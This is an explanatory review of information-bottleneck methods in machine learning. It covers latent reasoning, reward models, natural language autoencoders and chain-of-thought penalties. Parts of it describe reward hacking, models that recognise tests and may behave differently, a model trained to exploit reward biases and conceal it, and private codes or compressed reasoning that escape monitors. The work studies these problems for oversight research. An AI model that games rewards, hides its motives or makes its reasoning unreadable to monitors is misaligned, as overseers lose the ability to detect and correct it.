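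They then changed the data in two ways. In the first, they masked the relevant region of the input image but still built the oracle latents from that region. In the second, they made a diagnostic dataset of Tetris-like shapes. The model sees shape A, a rotated copy B and a third shape C, and must choose which of four options shows C after the same rotation. The helper image shows the rotation. The table gives LanteRn's accuracy after retraining on each dataset.

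| Input in the latent positions | Ordinary images | Masked images | Tetris-like shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Latents from an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Placeholders throughout training | 79% | 59% | 34% |

The comparison between ordinary and masked images isolates the effect of the bypass unusually well, because the method, questions and helper images stayed the same. The content of the latents made no difference when the bypass was open, but the right content added 14 to 16 points when it was closed.

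The shapes are a more realistic test, because the input image contains everything the model needs and the latents only save it the work of rotating. But the oracle score probably overstates how much the model reasoned. In the sample Viveiros and colleagues print, the helper image is labeled as shape C turned by the required 270 degrees, which is the correct answer, so the model may have needed only to match it to one of the options.

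With its own latent tokens, the model scored 33% on the shapes, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It had learned to read information from the latent tokens but not to write it into them. The answer stage had trained on perfect latents, but the model then had to use the ones it generated. Posterior collapse in text VAEs, by contrast, usually began with the decoder ignoring the latent variable.

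### Latent tokens that converge

The latent tokens were also nearly the same for every input. Viveiros and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For LanteRn on VisCoT, the average similarity between latents for different questions was about 0.98, compared with 0.60 between the oracle latents. When they matched each of the model's latents to the closest of 300 oracle latents, the match was correct at most 3.3% of the time for any method.

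*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same pattern three months earlier in Monet, LVR and a third model, Mirage. The latents grew more alike with each step, converging by the second step in LVR and by the fifth in Monet.

A channel can carry information even when its vectors are highly similar. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 still differ by a fifth of that length, and without noise a difference that size could carry a lot. The replacement tests are therefore stronger evidence that a channel is empty. Li and colleagues replaced every latent token in Monet with the same fixed vector on every question. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. They also wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the image regions that the latents should have described. Monet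 did worse with the latents alone than models that guessed from the question text.

Li and colleagues then built CapImagine, which describes the helper image in words. On V*, a test of fine visual detail, it was 85.9% accurate, and Monet was 83.3% accurate. When another model rewrote the descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 22.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that the text has a much stronger causal effect than latent tokens.

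That comparison is uneven because the altered text was deliberately misleading, while the replacement latents were only uninformative. Another result better shows how much the text contributes. The original model scored 76.4% before this training. Training on the same examples with a single placeholder in place of each description raised the score to 82.7%, and the descriptions added another 3.2 points. The model follows its written description closely enough that a false one ruins the answer, but a true one helps on only a few questions.

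### Coconut and LT-Tuning

Latent reasoning about text has a similar problem. Coconut, an early method, feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) argue in *Latent Thoughts Tuning* that hidden states are poorly suited to this because they are outputs, and differ from the word embeddings a language model normally takes as input. The mismatch should be worse in models with separate input and output embeddings, such as the largest model they test.

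Their method, LT-Tuning, mixes the hidden state h with an average of all word embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each word:

latent input = αh + (1 − α) × average embedding

Training has three stages. The model first learns from written reasoning, then learns to insert latent steps where its confidence in the next word is low, and finally switches to the mixed vectors. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic word problems for Llama models of three sizes.

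| Method | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 29.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Coconut | 25.2% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| LT-Tuning | 36.4% | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| LT-Tuning with hidden states only | not tested | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| LT-Tuning with placeholders | not tested | 41.1% | 61.6% |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, Coconut's latents for 20 different problems had almost merged after two steps, while LT-Tuning's were still spread out after six. Using only hidden states was also much worse than using placeholders, so badly formed latents did more harm than empty ones.

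The placeholder comparison is the best evidence that LT-Tuning's latents carry something useful. Placeholders give the model the same extra computation without any content, and at 8 billion parameters the model scored 7.2 points lower with them than with latents. However, placeholders did slightly better on one of the four problem sets. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether swapping latents between problems changes the answers.

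Coconut's loss doesn't penalize information, so the need to save bits didn't cause its latents to converge. If Liu and colleagues are right, the cause is a mismatch between the channel and its reader. Latents can therefore converge because of different faults, and a remedy for posterior collapse won't necessarily help Coconut.

### ReGuLaR: a prior that depends on the reasoning

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReGuLaR*, treat latent reasoning as a VAE. At each step, the model computes a mean and a standard deviation from the question and the earlier latents, and draws the next latent from that distribution. During training, the method also splits a written solution into segments, renders each one as an image of text, and passes the image through a fixed visual encoder and a small trainable adapter. The result, ẑ, becomes the centre of the prior for that step. The loss has three parts:

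1. The answer loss measures how well the model predicts the answer from the question and the latents.
2. The reasoning loss measures how well each latent predicts words from its segment of the written solution.
3. The KL term measures how far each latent's distribution is from a normal distribution centred on ẑ, with a standard deviation of 1.

Because the prior here changes with the solution, matching it can put information into the latent, whereas matching the fixed prior of an ordinary VAE removes all information from the code. Almudévar and colleagues use the same idea when they centre their prior on the true concept.

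ReGuLaR averaged 45.6% accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems with a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 26.6% for Coconut. Without the KL term, accuracy fell to 13.1%. With the KL term but without the reasoning loss, it was 41.9%.

These results don't establish that the latents avoid collapse. The adapter is trainable, so it could learn to output the same ẑ for every solution, and the model could then match the prior with latents that carry no information. The KL term favours this outcome, because any variation in ẑ that the model can't predict from the question raises the penalty. The other two losses discourage it. The reasoning loss is the more direct safeguard, because it depends on predicting words from the latent alone, whereas the answer stage can still read the question and bypass the latents in the usual way.

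Part of the KL term's benefit may come from preventing the latents from hurting accuracy. iCoT, a method that uses no reasoning steps, reached 24.6% in the same tests, nearly twice the accuracy of ReGuLaR without its KL term. The prior may simply keep the latents in a range that the rest of the network can handle. ReGuLaR also works with a single latent step. On competition mathematics, that version averaged 11.9% across four models, while a rival method that used 62 steps averaged 7.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to effective compression, but a model that barely uses its latents could give the same result. Swapping latents between questions would distinguish these explanations, but they report no such test.

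### Reward models, where a bottleneck seems to help

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains a language model to score well on it. The language model may engage in reward hacking, where it finds responses that score highly without being good, for instance by being long or overcautious. Miao, Zhang and colleagues proposed an information bottleneck as a defence in *InfoRM* (2024).

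Their reward model turns each prompt and response into a Gaussian code z and computes the score r from z alone. Training minimises

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + β × (KL_preferred + KL_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability, and each KL term compares a code with a fixed prior. This is the variational information bottleneck described at the start, with a human preference as the target. Miao and colleagues report that language models trained against it kept improving for longer, by an independent measure of quality, before hacking set in. They chose β by experiment, comparing the language models that resulted from different values.

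The earlier results on noisy labels suggest why a moderate β can work here. People often disagree about which response is better, so the target is noisy and the trade-off curve bends. By the formula for a noisy bit, a cue that agrees with the recorded preference 80% of the time, considered in isolation, drops out of the code when β exceeds 0.36. A cue that agrees 60% of the time drops out when β exceeds 0.04. Any β between these values removes the weak cue and keeps the strong one. But the penalty doesn't separate good reasons from misleading ones. If people chose the longer response 80% of the time, length would survive just as an equally predictive sign of real quality would.

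Miao and colleagues also noticed that hacked responses tend to have codes far from those of ordinary responses, which developers can use as a warning sign. Their 2025 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalises the language model for producing responses with such codes. This makes the warning sign part of the training signal, which carries the same risk as lowering the reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm.

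### Bypass and need compared

| Case | Another route to the output? | Did the task need the channel? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model with rounded scores | No | Yes | No leakage, but low accuracy if concepts are missing |
| Concept model with fractional scores | No | Yes | Scores carry extra information about the label |
| Hybrid concept model | Yes, 500 unlabelled numbers | In part | Accurate and correctable, but only partly readable |
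| Latent visual reasoning, ordinary images | Yes, the full image | No | Model ignores the latents |
| Latent visual reasoning, masked images | Only in part | Yes | Model uses oracle latents |
| Latent visual reasoning, Tetris-like shapes | Yes, but it requires a hard rotation | Yes | Model uses oracle latents but can't produce good ones |
| Reward model with a bottleneck | No | Yes | Channel stays in use, with less reward hacking reported |

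With an empty code, the reward model would give every response the same score, and the preference loss would stay at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The pressure to reduce this loss keeps the channel from collapsing as long as β is moderate. The reward model is also held to an easier standard than the others, because nobody has to read its code. It succeeds if the score is harder to exploit.

Concept models show that closing the bypass isn't enough when people need to read the channel. With no other route to the label, information the concepts leave out ends up in their scores, and incomplete lists of concepts made this worse. Developers also need to give a readable channel enough legitimate room for the information the task requires, or round the scores and accept lower accuracy.

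## Does a penalty keep the text readable when a model describes its own activations?

The readable scores in concept models depend on labels for what each score should contain, and nobody has such labels for most of what a language model represents internally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes an autoencoder that doesn't need these labels and whose code is ordinary English. One network turns an activation (the vector of numbers at one layer and one token of a language model) into a short description, and a second network turns the description back into a vector. The closer that vector is to the original, the more information the description must have carried.

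The two networks learn together, and the person who wants to read the description has no part in the training, so the networks can develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on a careful starting point and a KL penalty to keep the text readable.

### From activation to text and back

Both networks start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the embedding of one word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns its final state into a reconstructed activation. For an activation h and a description z, the error is

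‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer samples descriptions and gets a higher reward for those with a lower reconstruction error. The reconstructor meanwhile takes ordinary gradient steps to reduce the same error. No gradient passes back through the text.

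Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstruction error does not require the text to make sense. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as the variance explained kept rising.

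### What the KL penalty restricts

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the KL penalty as a comparison between the verbalizer's next-token distribution and the one it had after the warm start. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, follow the same recipe on the open model Qwen3-8B and list a penalty weight of 0.01 against the run's starting checkpoint. If AV is the current verbalizer and AV₀ the warm-started one, the penalty is

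β D_KL(AV(z|h) ‖ AV₀(z|h))

Both distributions in this penalty depend on the activation h, so unlike the similar KL term of a VAE, the penalty puts no upper bound on the information in the text. Matching the reference can preserve information, as with ReGuLaR's prior. A verbalizer that exactly matches its warm-started version writes the same informative text as that version.

Suppose the warm-started verbalizer always names the right topic out of eight equally common ones. Its text then carries ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of information about the activation. The KL term would be 2.08 nats if it were measured against the best fixed prior, but it is zero because it is measured against the warm-started verbalizer itself. A huge penalty weight would therefore return the text to its starting point, with 30% to 40% of the variance explained, rather than remove its information about the activation.

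The penalty also treats honest and dishonest changes alike. Suppose a text is equally likely to be about a dog or a cat, and the warm-started verbalizer can't tell which, so it writes each word half the time. It also begins one clause with "so" or "thus" at random. Reinforcement learning could teach it any of three habits:

- writing "dog" for dogs and "cat" for cats
- writing "so" for dogs and "thus" for cats, while still guessing the animal
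- writing "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats

Each habit gives the reconstructor one bit and adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL term. The penalty is much better at preventing gibberish, because a code made of five tokens, each with a 1% chance under the warm-started verbalizer, would add 23 nats.

So the penalty favours fluent text, but it doesn't limit how much information the text carries or favour true statements. The best protection for ordinary meaning in this example is the reconstructor's warm start. The reconstructor already associates "dog" with activations from texts about dogs, so using the word truthfully improves the reward immediately. It has not yet learned any such association for "so" and "thus". The advantage of "dog" depends on where training begins, and further training could erode it.

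*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test of how closely the text keeps to its starting point during training, using Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B. Every summary in the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The warm-started verbalizer reliably copied this sentence, so leaving it out moved the text away from the reference. Reinforcement learning still removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, or 12% of the run. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it carried no information, and it took up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens.

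That length limit caps the information, but very loosely. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so 150 tokens could hold about 2,500 bits.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five kinds of information that the activations should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies it. They trained verbalizers for three Claude models, and scores rose during training for all three. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 verbalizer's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

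The researchers also found that editing a description could change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, descriptions of its activation mentioned "rabbit", a word it had not yet written. The researchers replaced "rabbit", "habit" and "carrots" with "mouse", "house" and "cheese". They then reconstructed an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

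In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

The application most relevant to safety is detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description for any of them referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate of 16% for a test of destructive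 actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real conversations with users, the rate was below 1%.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect such a belief. Adding a vector associated with testing to the activations raised the measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic left the measure equal or lower in every case. Šekrst and Geld object that the measure would respond in the same way if the model were only detecting artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. Given these results, the descriptions probably track a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but calling that difference a belief requires more evidence.

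The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. On a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own written reasoning did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

Natural language autoencoders also helped in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide this. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. When auditors could search the pretraining data, which contained documents about the supposed biases,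 the autoencoder did not help.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide good evidence that a method that reads activations can do more than guess the nearby text and what a reader could infer from it. They took four models with released verbalizers and fine-tuned copies of each to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the copies the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. The verbalizers had never trained on these copies, but their descriptions of activations from the prompts named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations.

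Bazzani and Mossing report a similar result for facts that a model represents but can't readily state. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the original text.

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising each paragraph lowered the variance explained substantially, but a summary also removes information. These tests are good evidence that the descriptions don't hide a code in word order or the choice of synonyms. They can't detect a code in the claims, because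 a translation preserves what a description claims, even if it names a cat instead of a dog.

### How much do individual claims matter?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of their Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for recurring themes and checking important findings by another method. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims.

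Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims one at a time on a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction score is

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where ĥ is the reconstruction and the floor is the average cosine similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each claim, a language model made a minimal edit that replaced it with a false alternative. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this edit lowers the score by more than a threshold.

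The descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Nearly all the specific claims could therefore be replaced without much effect on the score meant to certify them.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the method can miss claims that do describe the activation. In a control test, a related method identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The measured grounding also depends heavily on the quality of the edits. When another language model made them, it often also rewrote material around the claim, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold.

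The score depended mostly on the gist of the description. Paraphrasing the text kept 89% of the score, while masking its content words kept only 4%. The activations themselves may hold few specifics in an accessible form. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed summaries may therefore invent the details it can't read.

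*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that good reconstruction does not require true descriptions. Claude wrote false statements about each snippet for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, the resulting system explained 68% of the variance, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A system that began with ordinary summaries explained 70%, and its share of plausible claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

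There are two possible explanations for the high score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to invent everything else, and that word is very useful for reconstruction. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the snippet, explained 67% of the variance. The false claims might also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode, which would make them a private code.

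### Private codes in a synthetic test

Dingeto tested for private codes in a setting where the truth of every claim is known. Small transformers learned to predict stories made from a template, such as one about Mia, who is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer read the activation after the story had given the name, place and object, but before it gave Mia's activity and the ending. The table shows one explanation, which had a reconstruction score of 0.94.

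| Detail | Story | Explanation | Drop in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity, not yet in the text | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending, not yet in the text | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The word "paint" can't be describing the activity, because the model hadn't reached that part of the story. Yet replacing "paint" harmed the reconstruction more than replacing the correct name did. The networks were evidently using the word to pass on other information.

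Such private codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across stories and a second template set in a marketplace. To confirm that the words had private meanings, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's output. For the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weak reconstructor. The result also held when the new reconstructor had trained on differently worded templates that shared only the key words, so the code lies in the choice of those words.

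This confirms the prediction that jointly trained networks can give words private meanings. It doesn't show that the KL penalty failed, because Dingeto's description of the sandbox training mentions a warm start and selection of the descriptions that reconstruct best, but no KL penalty. Adding one might not have helped much, because "market" and "forest" are equally fluent and the penalty doesn't depend on which word is true, as in the example of the dog and the cat.

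The small models could also be more prone to codes than the main systems because the sandbox verbalizer was a separate language model with no prior experience of the target's activations, while Anthropic's verbalizers are copies of the model they describe. For the released Qwen verbalizer, Dingeto attributes the false details mainly to missing information, and the rewording tests show no sign of a code in its phrasing. An independent reconstructor would be a stronger test for such large systems.

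### Why the obvious repairs failed

Dingeto tried to reduce ungrounded claims by rewarding the released verbalizer for grounded ones, both by selecting its best samples and by reinforcement learning. The rewarded measure improved, but an independent audit found no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

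Another repair is to train the target model so that its activations lie closer to their reconstructions, but this erased information. Suppose the text describes one part of an activation and omits the other. The best reconstruction then replaces the omitted part with its average, and the remaining error is that part's variance. Training can remove this error by making the omitted part the same for every input, which doesn't improve the description.

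In the sandbox, this happened at every penalty strength Dingeto tested. Even new probes could no longer read content that had been accessible before, so outdated probes were not the only problem. The model predicted text as well as before, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal the problem. This resembles posterior collapse, where training also lowers a loss by leaving less to communicate.

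The loss of information differs from ordinary drift, in which a model's representations change as training continues. Under drift, the accuracy of probes fitted to an earlier checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but the information was still there. A map fitted on paired activations from the old and new checkpoints, without any labels, restored the probes' accuracy.

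### RECAP and its costs

Dingeto's remedy is RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable in its activations. Small linear classifiers, called heads, predict those facts from a hidden layer, and training minimises

language-modelling loss + w × head loss

where w sets the weight of the second term. The correct answers come from the text itself, so the model can't satisfy the heads by removing the information.

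In the sandbox, independent probes then recovered the chosen facts with 100% accuracy, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New verbalizers trained on these models described the facts correctly almost every time. None of the five RECAP runs developed a private code.

Dingeto also continued training Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with heads that predicted whether certain words had appeared recently. Readability was measured by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a text containing the word higher than one without it. With 64 words, AUC rose from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99, while language-modeling loss increased by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss increased by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. In an earlier 512-word version, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and only independent probes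 showed that training had made nothing readable.

The text improved less than the activations did. In 44% of cases, new verbalizers stated words that had actually appeared, compared with 6% without RECAP. Some false words still affected the reconstruction. Larger reconstructors and direct rewards for truth did not close the gap. Dingeto therefore recommends checking claims with the probes and treating the text as a source of suggestions.

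Another test shows why the reconstruction score can't replace such checks. An adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word kept the score highest. The score fell only about 13% as much as it would with a random false word. Probes on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while those on the ordinary model were at chance.

RECAP has to remain part of training. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the heads, AUC fell from about 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 by step 2,000, close to the level without RECAP. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved more of the gain. The method also covers only facts that someone chose in advance. For the next 64 most common words, the probes did no better than on the ordinary model. A fact can also be readable without affecting what the model does, since changing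 the activation at that point barely altered the model's output.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies a state, but not necessarily whether it explains what the state does. For example, a description might say that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

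They contrast this with intervention. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal feature for Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably wouldn't have changed that way.

The rabbit-and-mouse experiment was also an intervention, and it partly answers this criticism. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link between the state and the output, but not that the state plays the role the words suggest. They have a point about words such as "belief". For a simpler claim, such as that the model is preparing to rhyme with "rabbit", a successful change of rhyme is the kind of evidence they ask for. The intervention provided that evidence, which a high reconstruction score would not have done.

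*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the same distinction on a released Qwen2.5-7B system. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned two descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation was chosen. This is a generous test, because a human reader never sees the activation and doesn't share any conventions the two networks may have developed. The right description was chosen over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original was chosen only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

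The result is weaker evidence about truth than it looks, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. Such descriptions contain many false details, so some comparisons are probably between two false claims, which would bring even a perfect judge's score closer to 50%. The result still shows that changing a single claim has little effect on the reconstruction, as Dingeto also found. All the altered claims were about the conversation, which a reader could check directly. Claims about the model's plans or motives, which matter more for safety, have not been tested.

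The gap matters less when an auditor can follow up a description with other evidence, as with the Russian replies. If a deployed model has a hidden goal, there may be no training error to find and no known answer to compare the description with. Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are therefore least available where the method would be most useful.

### When further training makes the text less useful

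If reconstruction and usefulness are different goals, improving one may eventually harm the other. Bazzani and Mossing tracked both through 12 training runs of 500 iterations each (Mossing also worked on the original paper). Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. But they got worse at naming a plausible method behind the model's answers to maths problems and at revealing a book's historical period, even as reconstruction kept improving. Two other measures stayed about the same, including whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

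They suggest that information useful for reconstruction displaced information useful to an auditor. We would expect this when the number of tokens is limited and the reward is based on squared error. If a feature accounts for a thousandth of the variance in the activations, conveying it perfectly adds at most 0.001 to the fraction of variance explained, however important the feature is for safety. A simpler explanation for the two measures that stopped improving is that the activations contain little more to report.

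Readable text can also be useless to an auditor if it only repeats the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its longest copied passages averaged 11.2 tokens, versus 2.8 for the ordinary version. A separate reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input, and no description, explained 64% of the variance, while the full system explained about 80%. The copying did not noticeably harm the verbalizer's results on the auditing tests.

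They also tried rewarding accurate claims. Doing so throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. Doing so only in the last 50 iterations made the claims substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness, although the descriptions became less sensitive to injected concepts. The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalized.

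## What happens when training limits the length or content of written reasoning?

Developers penalise the length of a language model's chain of thought because long reasoning is slow and expensive. They are also tempted to penalise its content when it describes behaviour they don't want.

### A price on every token

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.0005 per token, so a 40-token step reduces the reward by 0.02. A step that raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90% adds 0.30 to the expected reward before the penalty, so training should preserve it. A final check that raises the chance from 90% to 91% adds only 0.01, so the best policy omits it, as it would 40 tokens of filler.

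Training with a length penalty may fail to distinguish useful steps from padding. The reward for a correct answer covers the whole trace without identifying which steps led to it, while the penalty applies equally to every token. *Reasoning as Compression* calls this a "flat tax" and argues that it leads models to delete tokens regardless of meaning, including steps the answer depends on. A single penalty rate also suits few prompts, because it can be too high for hard problems and too low to remove padding from easy ones.

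The training algorithm can make a length penalty much stronger than its size suggests. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the others. If every response is correct, their rewards differ only by the penalty. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so the size of the penalty cancels out. The shortest trace is then reinforced equally whether the penalty per token is 0.0005 or a tenth of that. Written reasoning should therefore disappear first from questions the model already answers reliably.

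### Charging for surprise instead of length

*Reasoning as Compression* tries to charge for information. Because the answer stage can also read the prompt, the objective rewards a trace only for what it adds. With X as the prompt, Z as the trace and Y as the correct answer, training maximises

I(Z;Y|X) − βI(X;Z)

If a question mentions a train that leaves at 9:40, copying "9:40" into the trace can raise I(Z;Y) but leaves I(Z;Y|X) unchanged, so the copy only adds to the penalty.

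Neither quantity is easy to compute for text. For the first, the method substitutes a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the second, it uses a frozen language model Q that never sees the prompt:

I(X;Z) ≤ E[−log Q(Z)] − H(Z|X)

This is the rate of a VAE again, with Q as the prior. The entropy term H(Z|X) rewards varied output, which reinforcement learning algorithms can encourage with a separate bonus. The remaining reward is

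accuracy + β Σ log Q(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

The penalty for each token is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under Q. A token with 90% probability adds 0.11 nats, and one with 1% probability adds 4.6. An ordinary length penalty is the special case in which Q assigns every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token would then add 11.9 nats. The paper also shows that a penalty for missing a target length is equivalent to a prior that peaks at that length.

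The experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five sets of maths problems. At the milder of two penalty weights, average accuracy rose in all four groups of models while the traces got shorter. DeepScaleR-1.5B gained 1.5 points with traces about 24% shorter. Another method that penalised length, L3L1-Exact, lost 13.8 points on AIME24, a set of competition problems. It also shortened the reasoning a lot, so the two figures don't compare the methods at equal length.

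These are good results for efficiency, but accuracy and length don't show whether an overseer learns as much from the shorter text. A penalty on surprisal should discourage illegible shorthand better than a penalty on length, because odd strings of tokens are improbable under Q. But it also heavily penalizes some of the sentences a monitor most needs. An admission that the tests are easy to fool is improbable in an ordinary solution, and including it may not raise the score. Restating the problem also incurs a large penalty, since Q isn't given the prompt.

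Bakker and Anwar provide more direct evidence that compression can harm oversight. One of the three degraded models in their experiments had become harder to monitor because its chain of thought was compressed. Rewarding informative reasoning, which works against a penalty on the chain of thought, reversed some of the loss. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded.

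### Hiding the prompt from the answer stage

Markovian training closes the bypass that the conditional objective only accounts for. The model reads the question and writes a trace, and then a second pass predicts the answer from the trace alone. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues proposed the method in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024). The name refers to a Markov chain, in which each stage depends only on the one before it:

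question → trace → answer

An empty trace now leaves the second pass guessing, so the reward for correct answers keeps the channel in use.

The Markovian restriction can't improve the accuracy of an ideal reader, because H(Y|X,Z) is never larger than H(Y|Z), and it can easily make accuracy worse. Suppose an answer depends on three numbers in the question, and the trace leaves out each one 2% of the time. About 6% of traces then lack something the answer needs. An ordinary model could look back at the question for the missing number, but the Markovian one has to guess. The trace also has to repeat facts from the question, which the conditional bottleneck penalises, so training for self-contained reasoning works against training for short reasoning.

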